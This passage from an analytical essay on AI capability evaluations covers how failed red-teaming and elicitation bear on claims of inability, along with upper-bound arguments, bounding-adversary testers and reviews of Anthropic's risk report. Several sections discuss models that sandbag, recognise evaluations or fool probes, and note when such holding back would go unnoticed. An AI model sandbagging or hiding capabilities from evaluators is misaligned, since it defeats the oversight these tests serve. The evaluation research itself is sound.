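The arithmetic applies to any independent trials that end in success or failure, so it covers Larch 2's hardened programs as well as harmful outputs. A developer estimating how often users will receive harmful text cares about the difference between 0.1% and 0.05%, but to someone asking what a model can do, both rates mean that it can do the task occasionally, and a better scaffold might make it do so reliably. Harmful output also depends on whether the model refuses, so a model that writes an exploit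 once in a thousand requests may be able to write one every time.

Kaur therefore treats ability as a separate question. If a procedure produces a false success with probability ε, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε. A result with no successes hardly changes those odds if even a capable model would rarely succeed under the procedure.

### From failures to inability

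A low success rate with one procedure does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. Similarly, a physicist could try any number of antisymmetric guesses for the particle in a box without getting close to the ground-state energy, E0.

Here, "ability" means that some permitted procedure would solve at least 10% of hardened programs, and the evaluators' whole search counts as one test for it. To infer inability from a failed search, evaluators need to know the search's sensitivity, which is the probability that it succeeds when the ability is present. They also need its false-success rate, which is the probability that they record a success when the ability is absent.

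If 100 of 200 models have the ability, a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses it in ten of those 100. With a false-success rate of 5%, the search falsely succeeds on five of the other 100 models and fails on 95. It therefore fails on 105 models, ten of which have the ability. After a failed search, someone who started with even odds should give the ability a probability of 10/105, or about 9.5%.

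In general, if the prior probability is π, the sensitivity s and the false-success rate f, then

probability of ability after a failure = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With f at 5%, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Prior probability 10% | Prior probability 50% | Prior probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 34.5% | 82.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 45.7% | 88.3% |

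A failed search with a sensitivity of 0.2 barely changes anyone's mind. Someone who had strong reasons to expect the ability, such as its presence in a similar model, would still think it about as likely as not that the ability is there, even after a very good search fails.

How much a failed red-teaming campaign shows also depends on its false-success rate, which is how often it succeeds against acceptable models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones shifts the odds ninefold towards safety when it fails. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts to match that if the rates under comparison were 0.001 and 0.0005. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures provide less evidence than one failure of the better campaign.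 Kaur therefore objects to reporting only a campaign's success rate against unsafe models.

### Why repetition may add little

If a second search with a sensitivity of 0.9 is independent of the first and also fails, the probability of the ability drops from 9.5% to 1.1%. But if the first search missed the ability in ten models because the scaffold lacked a debugger they needed, repeating that search would miss it in the same ten. If the false successes also repeat, because they come from a fixed flaw in the scoring rule, the probability stays at 9.5% even after a hundred runs.

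Real searches probably fall somewhere in between. If we ignore false successes and suppose that five of the ten misses were bad luck and five would happen every time, further failures of the same search would lower the probability from 9.1% towards 4.8%, but never below it. To lower it further, the evaluators would need a search that fails for different reasons.

If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous replies, Kaur counts that as one trial. An independent repetition starts again with another person or random seed and carries nothing over. Kaur expects the most common misuse of the method to be counting every prompt in a campaign as a trial, which makes a failed campaign look like much stronger evidence than it is.

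Failures are harder to interpret when the search's sensitivity is unknown. Suppose the evaluators think their search has a sensitivity of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and it fails in ten independent runs. If they used the average sensitivity, 0.5, for every run, they would put the probability of the ability at about 0.2%. The correct figure is 23%, because the failures are also evidence that the search is poor. Ten failures almost rule out a capable model combined with a sensitive search, but they fit a capable model combined with a poor search quite well.

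The evaluators can't draw a firm conclusion from failures without some lower limit on the search's sensitivity. If the search could never have detected the capability, its failure leaves the probability that the model is capable unchanged, or raises it very slightly if an incapable model would sometimes have produced a false success. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that a failure alone is not strong evidence of inability, but it can be strong evidence if the evaluators know that their search usually succeeds when the model has the capability.

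Evaluators can estimate the sensitivity with a model known to have the ability, such as a password-locked one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. If the model under test behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, the estimate will be too high for that model, and its failures will be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the formula implies.

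### A trial with 153 novices

The best-known negative result from a large experiment comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested what people can do with a model's help. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks, randomly assigning 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

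The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it, but are hard to reconcile with a threefold increase. The researchers planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside the interval. A 40% success rate with models is very unlikely, since a standard interval for that group runs from 2% to 13%, but the trial doesn't rule out that models double a low rate.

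Whether this counts as evidence of safety depends on how large an effect would matter. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a trial inconclusive when its interval contains both no effect and the smallest important effect. By this rule, Hong and colleagues' trial is inconclusive for someone who worries about a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety, and the trial's interval excludes an increase that large. They ask researchers to choose such a limit beforehand and test whether the effect is within it, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

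Likelihood ratios support a similar conclusion. If we give each hypothesis its best-fitting unaided success rate, the observed counts are about two and a half times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and more than 30 times as likely as under a fivefold increase. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold increase but weak evidence against a doubling.

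Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered because so few people in either group finished. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are useful because they are based on effects that someone might care about. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* warns against calculating power from the effect a trial observed, since that only restates the p-value. A larger trial would help, but an interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With about 600 participants and the same ratio and success rates, the upper limit would be around 1.4.

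When complete success is rare, partial progress can be more informative. People with AI models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, although the main comparison slightly favored people without AI models.

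These results do not set an upper limit on what the models could do with more skilled users. The novices had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Each novice was in effect an elicitation procedure, and we do not know how reliably they would have drawn out a capability the models had. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

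*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models helped novices much more on biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. Physical work may be harder to help with, or the laboratory novices may have received worse advice.

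Bad advice was at least part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies only to novices using models from mid-2025.

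## Arguing that a model cannot do something

Physicists bound the ground-state energy E0 from below using information that no trial state contains, such as the second energy level in Temple's inequality or, in a relaxation, conditions that every physical state must meet. To put an upper bound on a model's ceiling, an evaluator also needs information from outside the tests, because the argument has to cover prompts and scaffolds that nobody has tried. Some arguments show that the system lacks something the task requires. Others limit the claim to what certain people could get the model to do in a certain period, which leaves fewer procedures to cover.

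### What the system never receives

The firmest upper bounds come from information the model lacks. Suppose someone picks a 64-bit number at random, and a program crashes only when it receives that number. If an attacking system cannot inspect the program and gets no feedback except whether each guess crashed it, its chance of finding the number in ten guesses is at most 10/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. This bound holds for every model, prompt and scaffold, including future ones, because even unlimited reasoning could do no better with the same information.

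The reasoning resembles relaxation in physics. Nobody can survey all the permitted procedures, so the evaluator instead analyses every possible computation on the same inputs, a larger set that is easier to analyse. The best of these computations is at least as good as the best permitted procedure.

Liu's example of the two random bits is a case of a general result of this kind: a system that cannot tell two situations apart must choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. If a patched server and an unpatched one send identical replies, for example, Larch 2 can only guess which is which. But the time each server takes to reply might be enough to tell them apart. The bound therefore assumes that the evaluators know every channel through which the system gets information. It also rarely applies to the abilities that worry people, because attackers can usually study their target.

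Limits on computation have a similar weakness. Suppose a system has to decide whether two random files of 10 million characters are identical, but can read only 9 million positions in each. If the files differ in one randomly placed character, the system misses it at least 10% of the time. But this limit disappears if the system can run a one-line comparison program. Likewise, the networks behind most language models do a fixed amount of computation per token, which leaves little room for a long calculation before a one-word answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets them do more computation. An evaluator might also argue that a task needs more computation than the whole budget allows. For most useful tasks, this assumes that nobody will find a faster method, which is rarely proven.

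An architectural limit on the bare model is weak evidence of what the model can't do with tools. Riegler and colleagues conclude from an experiment with a very small model and handcrafted tools that offensive capability is a property of the model, scaffold and evaluation protocol together, so a claim of inability has to specify all three.

### Knowledge removed from the training data

A developer can delete documents on a dangerous subject before training and argue that the model cannot reproduce facts that were not in its training data. This assumes that the developer also removed summaries and translations, that the model cannot infer the missing facts from the remaining data, and that nobody supplies them later. The argument can be almost conclusive for an arbitrary fact, such as a password. It is weaker for a method that follows from general principles, since a capable model might derive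 it.

Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method gives some evidence that missing knowledge can hold back even a strong model when nobody helps it, although Epoch did not design the test to study this. The models that had probably seen the SDPO paper did better than those that had not. They were also newer and more capable in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect.

An attacker can supply the knowledge that a model lacks. The permitted prompts for Larch 2 can be up to 20,000 tokens long, enough for a manual of about 15,000 words. If a model fails only because it has not read the manual, anyone who has the manual can paste it into the prompt. The argument from filtered data therefore covers only attackers who lack the knowledge and cannot give the model a search tool that finds it. It also fails if the attacker fine-tunes the model on the deleted material.

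### Failure on a necessary step

If nobody can complete a task without a certain step, the success rate on the whole task cannot exceed the success rate on that step. So an upper limit of 2.5% for the step is also an upper limit for the task, however good the model is at everything else. This holds even if the steps are not independent. The evaluators still have to show that the model cannot do the step, but repeating a single step takes fewer resources than repeating a whole task. They can also more easily find or train a model that does the step and use that model to check their search.

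Arguing that a model cannot do a task because it fails at one step assumes that the task cannot be done without that step. An attacker who cannot get a model to write an exploit may be able to buy one, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may pick up a missing part from its prompt. A model may also solve the problem in a way no person would, so the steps people take may not all be necessary.

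Failure on a long chain of steps is much weaker evidence of inability than failure on one identified step. Riegler and colleagues cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. A restricted Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. A model with a rate of 90% would complete the chain 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% about once in 1,300 attempts. The 80% model would probably fail every attempt in a normal test, although it can do most of the steps, and a person who stepped in at the few failures could finish the attack.

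Evaluators often use a looser version of the argument, testing a model on tasks that seem easier than the one they fear. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, tried this before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that the tasks could not provide an upper bound. To get one from testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

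METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, pursue poorly chosen measures of success. The results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic had shared a little more supporting evidence. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is a forecast from several weak signs, and METR wanted more time and information.

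How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to whether a model can do it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the source code. Agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. An evaluator who considered only the length of the work would have concluded that agents could not do them.

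### Inner and outer bounds

Liu proposes a scheme that bounds a system's abilities from both sides. It starts from a fixed budget and finite lists of situations and actions. A decision rule is a table with the probability of each action in each situation. The rules the system can carry out within the budget, together with random mixtures of them, form a region in the space of all such tables.

The inner region consists of the rules that evaluators have already seen the system follow, and mixtures of those rules. To find the outer region, evaluators choose many scoring rules, which Liu calls probes, and look for the best score the system can reach on each. If they know these best scores, or how far above their own results the best scores could be, they can exclude every table that would score higher. The remaining tables form the outer region, and the true region lies between the inner and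 outer ones.

Suppose Larch 2 classifies programs as safe or unsafe. Its best results so far are 85% on old programs and 65% on new ones, both achieved with the same decision rule, so its ceiling on an equal mix of the two is at least 75%. If the evaluators also know that each result is within five points of the best possible, the ceilings are at most 90% and 70%, and the ceiling on the mixed test is at most 80%, even if they never ran that test.

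The upper bound depends entirely on the five points, which can't be derived from the scores. Liu calls this known distance from the best possible result ε. If an untried prompt would bring the score on new programs to 95%, the ceiling on the mixed test could be as high as 92.5%. Evaluators can estimate ε by testing their search on planted abilities, but an estimate from other models does not guarantee the same ε for this one.

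The scheme also requires many probes. Ten multiple-choice questions with four options each give a table with 30 free entries. For a table of that size, Liu's formula requires about 10⁷⁰ probes to guarantee locating the region to within a distance of 0.1. A better choice of probes might need fewer, but Liu proves that the number must rise steeply as the required precision increases. If situations come from a continuous range, so that the same one never recurs, no finite number of probes improves the worst case.

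These results concern a complete map of what a system can do. An upper bound for one task needs only one probe and a trustworthy ε. Upper bounds are also easier to establish when a few situations make up most of the work. If the tested situations account for 98% of it, the other 2% can add at most two percentage points to the outer bound's error.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

Clymer, of Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as producing a number at least as high as the score that particular models will reach on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. Elicitation is then "a procedure that upper bounds the performance a model might achieve". Elicitation is usually understood only to raise a lower bound on the best result that any procedure could get from a model, but Clymer is bounding a different quantity, the results in one deployment. Attackers with little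 time and money will use only a small part of what is possible, so evaluators may be able to put an upper bound on their best result even if nobody can do so for every possible procedure.

Clymer divides the evaluation into four steps, which would look like this for Larch 2:

1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the number of hardened programs that criminals break into each month with the model's help.
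2. Build a test that resembles the harmful work or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the model's abilities until the result is at least as high as anything the deployment would bring out.
4. Extrapolate from the test to the measure of harm.

In the elicitation step, evaluators cannot observe future attackers, so they hire testers who are at least as capable and measure what the testers achieve. Clymer calls such testers a bounding adversary. If the attackers would do no better than the testers, an upper limit on the testers' success rate also applies to the attackers. For example, if the testers break none of 120 hardened programs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of their best procedure is 2.5%, and under this assumption the same limit holds for the attackers. The statistical calculation is the same as before, so extending the limit to attackers depends entirely on the assumption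 that they would do no better than the testers.

That comparison is about labour, skill and resources. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. The total number of attackers matters because each one adds another chance of success. Suppose a team of testers has an 80% chance of finding a method that works, and each of 50 attackers, working separately, has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one attacker finds the method is 92%, which is higher than the team's.

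Computing power matters too. Riegler and colleagues describe an automated search over scaffolds that ran for a week on 192 graphics processors. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, the search found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. A team that tries a dozen scaffolds by hand, however skilled, cannot stand in for an attacker with that much computing power.

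### Why the deployment has to stay fixed

Prompting and fine-tuning methods improve, so a team that matches today's attackers may not match next year's. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep working on the model for years and share what they find, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights. Clymer doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

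It is easier to argue that a model cannot do something when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can treat the deployment as fixed for a short period, test under slightly pessimistic conditions, and test again when methods improve. The testers can read the same new papers as the attackers, so they don't have to fall behind. This works only if the weights stay secure and the developer is able and willing to restrict the model when a new test shows that it has the capability. The developer can also invalidate the result by changing the deployment, for instance by giving the model a new tool.

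### Ruling out deliberate failure

Human testers can stand in for human attackers, but not for a model that performs badly in tests and well in use. For that case, Clymer replaces the model with a version that should do its best on the dangerous task. One candidate is a helpful-only model, trained to carry out every request, including harmful ones.

To justify using it, the developer lists reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or a habit of imitating what a person would write, and then argues that the training would have removed them. This is plausible for reluctance to do harm, which would show up on many dangerous requests during training. Sandbagging confined to a few important tests might never show up during training, so the developer needs other evidence that it is unlikely.

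Clymer suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while answering harder ones. A model that holds back on only a few tasks risks a conspicuous dip in its scores. If it holds back on many, engineers trying to improve it will probably train the behaviour away. But people will notice the dip only if they know roughly what score to expect. Clymer's counterexample is a model's ability to alter its own internal activations to fool a probe, for which nobody has a good prediction.

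In 2025, Clymer thought models could barely reason their way to sandbagging and probably could not do so reliably. That judgement has to be reassessed for each generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Forecasts with a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the ability evaluators measured and the level that would worry them. Clymer accepts that elicitation may miss some of a model's ability, provided that the margin covers the shortfall. Evaluators have to decide how large a shortfall to allow for.

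The evaluators can use earlier models' results to set an upper estimate. Suppose they know how much the best score of each of 19 earlier models rose in the six months after its first evaluation. If Larch 2 is in effect a random draw from the same group, its rise is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding all the others. If the largest earlier rise was 22 points and Larch 2 now scores 35%, the evaluators can give 57% as an upper estimate that has a 95% probability of holding. This calculation doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution of rises. With only four earlier models, the chance that Larch 2's rise exceeds all the others is 20%.

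The weak point is treating the rises as random draws. They may grow over time as people get better at building scaffolds, and a single new technique can raise every current model's score at once. For example, a margin of 22 points would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Evaluators should therefore keep a record of their forecasts. Out of 40 upper estimates at 95%, about two should turn out too low. If ten do, the margins are too small.

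A lack of user reports can also support a forecast. METR considers notable absences of evidence in its assessments. When many people use a model and would benefit from a certain ability, someone would probably have shown it publicly by now if the model had it. The argument depends on how likely people are to find the ability and talk about it, so it provides little evidence about unreleased models or criminals who keep their methods secret.

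### Anthropic's risk report

Developers already rely on such arguments when they decide whether their models are safe enough. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others include that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other forms of misalignment. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks.

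If a catastrophe requires both an ability and a harmful aim, its probability cannot exceed the probability of either. If there is a 2% chance that a model has the necessary ability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 2%, even if the model is certainly misaligned. A good argument for inability can therefore be enough on its own to show that the risk is low. But if the chance of the ability rises to 50%, showing that the risk is low depends almost entirely on evidence about aims and safeguards.

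Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), take a similar position in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

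The review was fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses an argument without running new tests on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's confidence had already fallen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions "very low" in February, then raised it to "low" in August after several security incidents. In its August report, Anthropic also concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached its threshold for a worrying acceleration of AI research. It sets that threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to help.

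METR examined the research question with much more access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true if the threshold lies well below the level of real danger, as an early warning should. But if reviewers cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the threshold no longer gives a clear warning, and the model's safety depends on how much margin remains beyond it.

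### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart accept only lower bounds, with an exception for human attackers, because nobody can tell how complete an elicitation effort was. Their caution fits cases like Mythos 5, whose abilities exceeded what the hardest available tasks could measure. Applied strictly, though, it would rule out judgements that almost everyone makes, such as that a model with a few million parameters and no tools could not run a research project for a month. Barnett and Thiergart would seem right to reply that this confidence comes from knowledge about small models, not from the models' failures, and that we have less such knowledge about stronger models.

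Other evaluators accept a probabilistic upper estimate. They forecast a range of abilities and treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the range crosses a threshold. METR made this kind of judgement, though without a number, when it concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate long projects. Whether such a forecast is reliable depends mainly on how well earlier models predict the next one. How much error is tolerable depends on the harm. If each forecast has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 independent forecasts is wrong is 64%, which might be acceptable for petty fraud but not for a catastrophe.

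Clymer's bounds apply to a specified adversary in a fixed deployment. They don't have to cover every procedure, which would be impossible, but they depend on describing the adversary correctly. A claim about lone criminals does not cover a government. It also does not cover a misaligned model that acts for itself, unless the developer can show that the model did not hold back during evaluation.

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what the evaluators want to permit. A company that hosts a model can act on a claim that holds for three months, because it can test the model again and withdraw it. Someone who publishes the weights needs a claim that covers everybody who will ever use them. Only claims based on hard limits on information or computation last that long, and those limits seldom apply to the abilities in question. Barnett and Thiergart's position is safer for published weights,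 but applying it to a hosted model means discarding evidence that a careful team can provide.

### A model statement

Any claim that depends on a fixed deployment needs dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, confines its assessment to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A claim meant to guide decisions about the coming months also needs a date on which it expires. The evaluators of Larch 2, the invented model, could write:

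*We think it about 90% likely that, between 1 October and 31 December 2026, no criminal group of the kind described below could use Larch 2 to solve 10% or more of hardened programs.*

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 2, version of 3 August 2026, on the developer's servers |
| Adversary | At most three groups, each with four security specialists, one month and $20,000 |
| Methods covered | Any prompt, and any scaffold that the groups could build or find |
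| Not covered | Fine-tuning, stolen weights, governments, and the model acting by itself |
| Testers | 12 specialists for six weeks, with $200,000 and with the model's safeguards off |
| Result | The testers' best procedure solved none of 120 new hardened programs |
| Check on the testers | They recovered a planted ability in 18 of 20 other models |
| Margin | The test limits the best procedure to 2.5%, and the claim allows almost 10% |
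| Ends early if | Someone steals the weights, the developer adds tools or fine-tuning, or a new scaffold raises the score on ordinary programs by more than ten points |
| Expires | 31 December 2026 |

The testers put in 72 person-weeks, compared with about 52 for the three groups combined, and had more than three times as much money. These figures support the substitution but don't prove it, since the groups might include someone unusually good. The estimate of three groups could also be wrong, and anyone making the claim should give the estimate's source.

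The 90% comes from the check on the testers. With 18 successes in 20, the one-sided 95% lower limit on their sensitivity is about 72%. Suppose that before the search the evaluators gave Larch 2 a 25% chance of having the ability, and that the search has a false-success rate of 5%. After the failed search, the chance that Larch 2 has the ability is

0.25 × 0.28 / (0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.09

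or 9%. Real abilities may be harder to find than planted ones. If the true sensitivity were only 50%, the figure would be 15%, and the evaluators should report this alongside the main result.

One verified solution to a hardened program would not refute the claim, because the claim allows for some successes. But the testers found none, so a solution would be a reason to test again. After 31 December, the evaluators can either repeat the search with methods published in the meantime or withdraw the claim.
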